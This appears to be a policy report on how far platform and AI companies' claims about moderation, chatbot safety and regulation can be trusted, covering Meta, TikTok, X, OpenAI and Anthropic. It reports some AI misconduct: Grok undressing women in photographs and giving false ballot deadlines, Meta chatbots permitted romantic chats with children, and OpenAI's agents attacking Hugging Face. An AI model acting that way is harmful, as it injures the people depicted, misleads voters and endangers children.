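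Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better test, and by that measure the gain looks smaller. Kaplan's rough estimate implied 80 to 90% before the change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 they were about 91% and 92%. Meta prefers to say that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post. That is also true, but Meta counts hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million mistakes.

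Meta also says prevalence has stayed stable in most areas. The main exception is violent and graphic content. Its prevalence on Facebook was about 0.06 to 0.07% before the change, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The later figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and the latest edition of its main report, the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

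| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Better-trained reviewers labelled the samples differently |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to Meta's detection technology |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta credits its own technology when prevalence falls and blames measurement or outside events when it rises. These explanations may be correct, but outsiders cannot check them without the samples. Comparisons will also become harder because Meta said in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence.

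The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, looked at Facebook comments aimed at members of Congress. According to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, CCDH found that hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000 after Meta reduced content moderation, and that bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 to 39,900. CCDH counted the comments with an AI classifier that was right about 79% of the time. This makes the totals unreliable, but the increase is more credible because the classifier would have made similar errors in both periods. It is hard to say how much of the increase Meta caused, since Trump returned to office less than two weeks after the announcement and political argument probably became angrier anyway.

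Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported. Meta's and CCDH's findings can both be true, because comments on lawmakers' pages are a tiny share of what people view on Facebook. Meta had also narrowed its definition of hateful conduct, so some of the comments CCDH counted may no longer have broken the rules. The ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, collected 337,763 comments from the pages of Jewish members of Congress in early 2025 and also concluded that Meta should reconsider.

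### The claims of YouTube, TikTok and X

These three platforms emphasise different figures, so readers cannot rank the platforms. YouTube publishes a "violative view rate", its name for prevalence. The rate was 0.16 to 0.18% when YouTube first published it in April 2021. YouTube has since relaxed some rules, which by definition lowers the rate. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that moderators were to leave up videos in the public interest unless more than half of the content broke the rules, whereas the limit had been a quarter.

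TikTok emphasises removals, reporting that it took down about 211 million videos in the first quarter of 2025, roughly 99% of them before any user reported them. It later restored about 7.5 million, or 3.6%. The number removed by mistake may be higher, because TikTok restored only those where somebody noticed the mistake.

X reported in September 2024 that it had suspended 5.3 million accounts in six months, compared with 1.6 million in the first half of 2022, before Musk's purchase. The increase could reflect stricter enforcement, more abuse or more automated spam accounts. X no longer gives researchers the broad data access that the study by Tonneau and colleagues relied on, so the study would be hard to repeat.

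### Findings under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives officials a way to test platforms' claims about content moderation. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create, and let users report illegal content and appeal against removals. The European Commission can demand internal documents and impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. Before imposing a fine, it usually publishes preliminary findings, which the company can contest.

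A platform can have a high proactive removal rate and still have a serious scam problem. Meta said it removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), millions of scam advertisements still generated billions of impressions in the EU, and Meta had no adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post such advertisements in bulk. These findings are not final.

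In October 2025, the Commission had also objected to how hard Meta made it to report illegal content. Users in the EU needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the reporting tools, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). This undermines Meta's decision earlier that year to rely more on user reports. It also casts doubt on the proactive rate, since a platform will itself find most of what it removes if few users manage to file reports. Meta has now made binding commitments to cut the clicks to two and let users explain their appeals within four months. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, welcomes the easier reporting but points out that problems such as unjustified account suspensions remain.

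The Commission has concentrated on TikTok's design. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a CCDH overview by Sarah K (2026), describes preliminary findings on infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. The European Commission (2026) announced a further preliminary finding against TikTok in November. That month, Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that the EU wanted changes to the feed. TikTok's 99% proactive rate does not answer this objection, because each video can comply with the rules while the feed as a whole steers a depressed teenager towards hundreds of videos about despair.

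In December 2025 the Commission issued a final decision against X and fined it €120 million, the Commission's first penalty under the DSA. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists breaches that include a paid blue checkmark that deceived users and an inadequate archive of advertisements. X had also restricted researchers' access to public data. The fine concerned evidence outsiders would need to determine whether X removed too little content, but it did not establish that X had done so.

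In October 2024, the Commission asked YouTube how its recommendations affect elections, mental health and children. Such a request is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

### Chatbots, children and self-harm

A platform moderates what its users write, but a chatbot maker is also responsible for what its own product writes. Most conversations with chatbots are private, so outsiders can't sample them as they can public posts.

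OpenAI has published some of the most informative figures. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI judged that its updated model responded as intended 91% of the time, up from 77%. OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and scored the answers, and because the conversations were chosen to be difficult, the results don't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. In August OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, when a person in distress may need them most.

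Company policies on children are particularly hard to check from outside. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and said it would estimate users' ages. A month earlier, Reuters had revealed that Meta staff were working from internal guidelines that differed from the company's public rules and allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples allowing such conversations mistaken and removed them.

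### Grok and sexual deepfakes

xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people when, in late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, citing the New York Times and CCDH, put the number at 1.8 million or more sexualised images of women in nine days. That is about 200,000 a day.

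xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January X said it had stopped Grok's account there from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Musk would also block Grok from making sexualised images in places where they are illegal, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Grok Targeted by EU for Possible DSA Transgressions* (2026). A limit based on local law protects people unevenly. A user in a country without such a law could still make an image of a woman who lives in a country that has one, and the image could then spread there.

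The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation on 26 January into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to the platform. Evidence that X later removed images quickly would not be enough to show that it did. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the investigation would determine whether X had treated Europeans' rights as "collateral damage of its service", DW reported.

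The case also shows why a written ban is weak evidence of how a product behaves. xAI could have tested beforehand whether Grok would undress people in photographs, and making the model refuse would have prevented the harm more reliably than removing images after strangers had seen them. Other companies face the problem in the advertisements they host. Meta removed more than 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps between November 2025 and January 2026, although that figure does not show how many people saw them first.

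### When companies report users to the authorities

Chatbot makers also moderate by watching for dangerous users. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman after Anthropic alerted them that she had told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police at the time. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026.

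*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examines what six companies disclose about referring private conversations to the state. The researchers drew up eight criteria, partly from American rules on when therapists and email providers may break confidentiality. For example, a referral should concern serious harm to life or safety, a person should review it first, and the company should publish the facts that determine whether a referral is made. Three of the researchers independently judged 27 public documents, and in the final judgments all three agreed on 41 of 48 points.

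| Company | Risks that may lead to disclosure | Does it say that a person decides? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible harm to others; its privacy policy is broader | Yes |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | No |
| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety | No |
| Meta | Emergencies, but also fraud and threats to rights or property | No |
| Microsoft | Emergencies, but also crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | No |
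| xAI | Threats to rights, property or personal safety | No |

OpenAI's safety notice is the narrowest, and in August 2025 the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. But its privacy policy lets it share information with governments for purposes that include protecting property, and OpenAI does not say which document takes priority. Cheon and colleagues conclude that if the privacy policy does, no company has limited referrals to threats to life or safety. None of the six companies publishes the specific facts that trigger a referral, requires an identifiable target, or promises to tell the user afterwards.

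The study covers only documents, so a company with vague rules may still act carefully. The researchers proposed some of the criteria themselves, including human review, which the laws they drew on do not require. Their central complaint is still fair, because users cannot predict what will happen to a private conversation.

A clear threshold for reporting users to police would involve a difficult trade-off between missing attackers and reporting innocent people. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI said it could refer users who had not explicitly stated a target, a method or a time. That may catch more attackers, but attackers are very rare. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning an attack, and the company reports 90 of them. If it also wrongly reports one in 100,000 of the others, police will receive about 5,000 innocent people's conversations, and fewer than 2% of the reports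 will concern a real attacker. Cheon and colleagues would normally require an imminent threat to an identifiable target before a user is reported, with a narrow exception for concrete preparations such as buying a weapon.

### The free-expression argument

Platforms argue that moderation rules lead them to remove lawful speech. A law that fines a company for leaving up illegal posts, but not for deleting legal ones, gives the company a reason to delete anything doubtful. Automated systems make the problem worse because they misclassify insults, jokes and quotations as hate. In January 2025 Zuckerberg accused Europe of "institutionalizing censorship" through its laws.

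In the United States, companies also argue that the First Amendment protects their own choices about what to publish. The Supreme Court accepted in 2024 that selecting and arranging posts can be protected expression for a platform. This argument protects the company's freedom, which can differ from its users', and it covers deleting lawful posts as much as leaving up abuse.

X sued on First Amendment grounds over a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. A federal appeals court held in September 2024 that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, and the state agreed in February 2025 to stop enforcing it. American legislators may therefore find it hard to make platforms disclose some of the evidence that would show whether their claims are true.

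The worry about mistakes is well founded. Tonneau and colleagues found that no automated system they tested could remove most hate speech without also removing a lot of legitimate speech. They concluded that companies should use AI to choose which posts people review, and leave the decisions to people. About half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that the best systems ranked as most suspicious. On their estimates, preventing 80% of users' exposure to hate would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue in English and 7.9% in all eight languages they studied, which is expensive but feasible. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of revenue. Companies that replace reviewers with AI in the name of free expression may therefore leave up more hate and delete more lawful speech.

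European law also gives users some protection against wrongful removal. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* describes easy reporting and appeals as essential to users' rights, especially freedom of expression. But users can appeal a removal only after it happens, so platforms still have an incentive to delete too much. Abuse can also silence people. Daniel Kelley of the ADL said that users who face harassment often withdraw from online spaces.

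The argument is strongest for political opinions whose harm people dispute, and much weaker for the cases regulators have recently pursued. These include scam advertisements with faked celebrity endorsements, which are paid commercial fraud, and photographs of women that Grok has altered to undress them, which involve no debate.

### The 2024 accord on AI in elections

In February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, TikTok and X. The accord covered realistic AI-generated audio, video and images that fake the words or actions of candidates and officials, or mislead people about how to vote. The signatories promised to assess their models, develop ways to label or trace such content, "seek to" detect it on their platforms, and tell the public what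 they were doing. They did not promise to ban such content, and no outside body checked their work.

OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of American candidates in the month before the November election. Meta reported 590,000 refusals by its image generator. Like figures for removed items, these count the companies' actions, not the deceptive images that got through. Meta also said that AI-generated material made up less than 1% of the misinformation on elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers had rated. This suggests that AI-generated misinformation was less widespread than feared, though it does not show that the accord was the reason.

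X's record was worse. In August 2024, five state election officials complained to Musk that Grok had given users false information about ballot deadlines. Grok then began directing people with election questions to an official voting website. Also that August, X gave subscribers a new image generator that readily produced realistic fake pictures of candidates.

The companies wrote the accord for one year's elections. Weeks after that year ended, Meta dropped the American fact-checkers whose ratings it had used for its figure of less than 1%. In August, during the 2026 midterm campaign, the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026) wrote to Meta that deepfakes of candidates were circulating as "standard campaign content". The letter cited confirmed cases in the Senate races in Texas and Georgia, including an advertisement with a lifelike fake video of a candidate.

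## How far stated positions reflect self-interest

A company can support regulation because it expects the rules to hurt its rivals more than itself. The economist George Stigler described this form of regulatory capture in 1971, and critics of AI companies usually rely on his version. Their argument has four premises:

1. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a large company as for a small one.
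2. Large companies can afford that cost, while some small rivals cannot and leave the market or never enter it.
3. The large companies gain more from weaker competition than they spend on compliance.
4. They have enough influence over lawmakers to get such rules passed.

Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million. If the small company closes and its customers bring the large one $50 million in extra profit, a rule that looks like a burden leaves the large company $45 million better off.

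In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define regulatory capture as industry influence that results in policy harmful to the public interest, so influence alone does not qualify. Their definition also covers companies that lobby for weak rules or none. In early 2024 they interviewed 17 AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Most worried more about weak rules than about rules that shut out competitors, and most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

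By this standard, some accusations of capture go too far. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms and found that companies were often defended with the claim that regulation stifles innovation, which was among the most common justifications. This shows how companies try to influence policy, but they have captured it only if the resulting rules were worse for the public.

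The second premise is weak for most American frontier laws because they exempt small developers from the expensive duties, as California's SB 53 does. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, concedes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers to competition.

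The fourth premise is stronger. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials know less than the companies they regulate. Officials then have to ask the companies for advice, so capture can happen without corruption.

*AI titans influencing regulation* (Chalfant, 2026) presents a debate between Nathan Leamer, who runs a group affiliated with an industry-backed political committee, and Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence. Leamer warned that excluding companies would produce "ignorant policy". Hauser replied that government should collect companies' information without letting them write the rules. This distinction addresses much of Leamer's objection, although officials still need enough expertise to interpret what companies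 tell them.

### A rule can favour large companies and still reduce risk

Requiring laboratories to keep smallpox in sealed buildings favours those that can afford them, but it also protects the public. So a critic who shows that a company would profit from a rule has given a reason to examine the rule closely, but must still show that it does too little good. Several kinds of evidence can help distinguish a rule's benefit to companies from its benefit to the public.

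| Evidence | Suggests the rule mainly limits competition | Suggests the rule mainly reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | All developers, however weak their models | Developers of models that could do serious damage |
| A cheaper rule that would work as well | Supporters reject it | Supporters accept it |
| Effect on the companies that support it | They already do what it requires | They have to make expensive changes |
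| Results after a few years | Fewer new competitors and as many accidents | Fewer accidents |

The results of frontier AI laws would be the best evidence of how far companies' positions reflect self-interest, but the laws are too new to provide it. For now, outsiders have to rely mostly on what the rules say and how companies behave while lawmakers are still deciding.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

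Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is sincere. A company that says it supports "sensible regulation" risks very little, because it can later call any particular bill unreasonable.

The cost to a company of endorsing a specific bill depends on how much the endorsement raises the bill's chance of passing. Suppose that looking responsible is worth $50 million to a company, and that the proposed law would cost it $500 million. If its endorsement raised the bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, the expected cost would be $100 million, and a company that cared only about its image would stay silent. If the endorsement raised the chance by one point, the expected cost would be $5 million, and even an insincere company would endorse the bill. An endorsement therefore costs a company little if the bill is certain to pass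 or fail anyway.

OpenAI and Anthropic risked little when they welcomed New York's RAISE Act after its final amendments. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts proposal is better evidence of sincerity because that bill could still fail, although the bill would burden Anthropic less than its rivals.

### What lobbying totals show

Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, gives these totals for companies' federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

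| Company | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | Compared with earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly three times as much |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly twice as much |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Such totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, including taxes and data centres.

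Adding companies' lobbying spending together can mislead further. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. But Anthropic wants tighter controls on exports of AI chips and Nvidia opposes them, so part of that money paid for lobbyists to argue against each other. Rising totals show that companies think Washington's decisions matter more than before, but an outsider needs their letters, draft bills and proposed amendments to learn what they want.

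### Money in the 2026 elections

Spending on elections is easier to interpret because the money supports or opposes named candidates. Most of it goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

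The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has received substantial support from Anthropic.

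Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher. Because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted regulation. But the spending against Bores indicates how strongly Leading the Future's donors opposed laws like his, and it showed other state legislators that sponsoring one might draw similar opposition.

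A committee's spending does not always match its stated aims. Hashim and Irwin point out that Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. A committee may back a likely winner to gain goodwill, even if it dislikes some of the candidate's bills. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

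In the Bores race, the side that wanted regulation spent more. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, head of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, who told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Meta's spending does fit his description. Fast Company Middle East's *Where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and other AI giants stand on regulation* reports that in September 2025 Meta put "tens of millions" of dollars into a super PAC to fight AI rules it considers harmful. That spending makes it more believable that Meta wants what it says it wants on state rules, though it does not make Meta's position right.

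### Does Leading the Future represent OpenAI?

Brockman described his donation as personal. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), OpenAI wrote that no outside political group represented its views. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* quotes the company as saying that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI".

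OpenAI's statement is legally accurate, but it leaves out how close the company was to Leading the Future. Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's policy work, was one of several people who advised on setting up the group. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* adds that people in AI policy believe he chose one of its leaders. Because OpenAI's president helped fund the group and Lehane helped create it, outsiders can reasonably treat its aims as evidence of what OpenAI's leaders want.

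Brockman's donation to Leading the Future is poor evidence of what OpenAI's staff want. Employees criticised it, and in July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival committee, the Guardrails Alliance. Brockman told staff in June that he had no plans to give more, although Leading the Future had announced a second $25 million, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages to describe the pressure on him. He told staff that the committee had become a distraction but did not say he had changed his mind about regulation, so his withdrawal mainly shows that employees can cause trouble for their company over a political position.

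### Anthropic's $40 million

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit linked to the Public First super PACs, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The nonprofit's priorities include requiring transparency from AI companies, controlling chip exports, and opposing efforts to override state laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Announcing the second gift, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should ultimately be able to block dangerous models.

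Neither donation could pay for election campaigning. News reports in February assumed the first one would, and Anthropic did not correct them. It disclosed the restriction in April, when a journalist asked whether the gift complied with a law that bars government contractors from making political contributions (Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*). For two months, Public First appeared to have more money to oppose Leading the Future in elections than it did.

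The restriction limited the money's political effect without removing it. Public First Action ran an advertisement that praised Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement need not count as campaigning because it did not tell anyone how to vote. The gifts may also have let the group spend more of other donors' money on elections, because such a nonprofit generally has to keep election work below half of its spending. If it spends $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections. Dario Amodei also gave Public First $1 million of his own money, which the company's restriction did not cover.

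Anthropic's $40 million is moderate evidence that its position goes beyond self-interest, because it gave up a large sum to promote rules that would bind it. But Anthropic sells its models partly on their safety, so publicity about AI risks can help its business. By October it was also privately offering lawmakers a bill that would have overridden state frontier laws in return for a weak federal standard. Public First Action opposes that trade, and the bill was weaker than the position Anthropic had funded a public campaign to promote.

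### Public and private positions

The best-documented gap between a company's public and private positions concerns OpenAI and the EU's AI Act. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems, then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. That June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) presented documents showing that OpenAI had asked European officials for lighter rules in 2022.

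In a seven-page paper from September 2022, OpenAI argued that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as "high risk", a category in the EU's draft AI Act with strict duties on transparency and human oversight. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote. It also asked officials to drop an amendment that would have put text or images in this category if people could mistake them for human work, and to rely on labelling instead. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not contain the amendment. OpenAI may have had some influence on that, but Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to reduce the burden on developers of general-purpose models.

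The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. OpenAI wrote its paper before it released ChatGPT, and a company can want licences for future models that might be dangerous while opposing strict duties on a weaker one. Altman also criticised the EU's proposals openly in May 2023. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had commented at policymakers' request and that the Act had since changed substantially.

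Still, both positions suited OpenAI commercially. Strict European duties would have applied to products it already sold. Licences for the most powerful systems would have affected few companies, and OpenAI was among those best able to get them. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now noted that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but resisted making them a legal minimum. Comparing a company's own precautions with the rules it resists is a useful test, because a company that already takes a precaution loses little if the law requires it, unless the law is badly worded or the company wants to be free to stop.

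Trade groups also let companies oppose a bill without doing so in their own names. Tech:NYC, whose members include Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, opposed New York's RAISE Act, but Microsoft itself has taken no known public position on the bill. Membership is weak evidence of what any one company wants. Anthropic, for example, disagreed with TechNet over SB 1047. But a company that disagrees with its trade group can say so publicly, and if it stays silent it still benefits from the lobbying.

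### How OpenAI's position changed

| Date | What OpenAI asked for | Political setting |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | An agency to license the most powerful systems | Governments were preparing rules on AI |
| August 2024 | Federal rules instead of California's SB 1047 | States were starting to act before Congress |
| March 2025 | Relief from state rules for companies that cooperate voluntarily | The new administration favoured deregulation |
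| June 2026 | Binding federal rules, with no power to block a release | The White House was reviewing models before release |
| September 2026 | Mandatory testing and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face |

OpenAI's tone also varied within 2026. In June, according to Fast Company Middle East, Altman told a Senate committee that developers should not need government approval before releasing a model. In July, he wrote in the Financial Times that governments, not AI companies, should set the rules. The two views are compatible, but someone who read only the Financial Times article could easily have thought that OpenAI wanted officials to control releases.

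New evidence of risk cannot explain why OpenAI asked for less binding rules in 2025 than in 2023, because models became more capable over that period. It better explains OpenAI's position in 2026, the year of Mythos and the Hugging Face attack. The attack probably contributed to OpenAI's September requests for stricter rules, though OpenAI had already called for binding rules in June.

Political change best fits the timing of OpenAI's changes in position. The company asked for licences when governments wanted to regulate, for voluntary cooperation when the White House did not, and for binding rules once officials and voters had become more worried. If this explanation is right, OpenAI's support for binding rules should weaken if Washington loses interest in regulation again.

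Commercial interest is harder to test because it could explain every step. Licences might have held back rivals in 2023, relief from state laws would have cut OpenAI's costs in 2025, and a national standard could now prevent stricter state laws. A more useful, narrower version is that OpenAI supports binding rules close to its existing practice and resists those that would cost it much more. Its opposition to the Massachusetts evaluations in August fits this version. If OpenAI backed the MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release, that would be good evidence against this version.

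The most likely account combines all three explanations. Politics determined when OpenAI changed its position, the Hugging Face attack probably made its latest requests stricter, and commercial interest helps explain which rules it still opposes.

### How Anthropic's position changed

Anthropic moved more steadily towards stricter rules. In 2024 it argued against detailed mandates, in 2025 it endorsed a disclosure law, and in 2026 it called for the government to have the power to block models. New evidence explains this shift fairly well, since Anthropic made its strongest proposals after Mythos.

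Political change explains less of Anthropic's positions. In 2025 Anthropic opposed the moratorium on state AI laws while larger technology companies lobbied for it. The leaked draft bill of October 2026 departs from this pattern, and self-protection is a plausible reason for part of it. Anthropic's record therefore gives outsiders good reason both to take its general concern about risk seriously and to read its bills closely.

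### The dispute over open-weight models

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic warned policymakers about powerful models whose weights anyone can download. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said closer scrutiny of these models could amount to regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The charge is plausible because free models compete with the ones OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

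The headline overstates OpenAI's position. A spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese open-weight models "are not an argument against openness" and that OpenAI supported open models within a national framework, which it did not describe. OpenAI's warnings focused more on distillation. Amodei argued more broadly that a developer cannot withdraw open weights, update their safeguards or prevent misuse.

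| Company | Business model | Position on open weights | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models | Stresses that developers lose control of released weights | Yes |
| OpenAI | Sells access to closed models and has released some smaller ones | Supports openness within a national framework, but warns about distillation | Yes |
| Meta | Has released the weights of its Llama models | Objected to duties on open-source developers in SB 1047 | Yes |

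All three positions match the companies' business models, but this does not show that any of the companies is insincere. A company that thinks open weights are dangerous will keep its own weights closed, and will then benefit if the law restricts open models. Because of this match, the companies' statements provide little independent evidence about the risk. A position against a company's own interest would be stronger evidence, such as Meta accepting liability for altered copies of its models, or Anthropic opposing a restriction on open models because it went too far.

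Outsiders therefore have to judge the arguments on their merits. Amodei's point matters a great deal for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and much less for a small model that summarises documents. Open models also have benefits that companies selling closed ones have less reason to mention. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese open models would be a "big problem" for research, because researchers can study and modify them more freely.

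A rule aimed at risk would require open and closed models to be tested for the same dangerous abilities, and would restrict open release more tightly only for models that had them. Restricting all open models, or all models from one country, would protect American companies from competition whether or not the models were dangerous. Rules on distillation could stop rivals from copying American models cheaply, but advocates of open models fear that such rules would also restrict developers who had copied nothing.

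### How to judge a new statement

1. Identify the rule the company supports, including who would enforce it and whether anyone could stop a release. If the company names no rule, treat the statement as cheap talk.
2. Compare the rule with what the company already does. Support means more if the rule would force the company to make expensive changes and its endorsement could affect whether the bill passes.
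3. Look for the same position in the company's draft bills, letters to legislators and trade groups' submissions. Where they conflict, give more weight to the specific text it asked lawmakers to adopt.
4. Check its political spending and its leaders' donations, including any limits on how recipients can use the money.
5. Compare the statement with the company's earlier positions. If the position has changed, check whether the change followed new evidence, an election or a threat to its business.
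6. See whether people with no financial stake in the result support the same rule, and whether a milder rule would work as well.
7. Judge the argument separately from the motive. A company can profit from a rule that the public needs, and can sincerely support one that would do harm.
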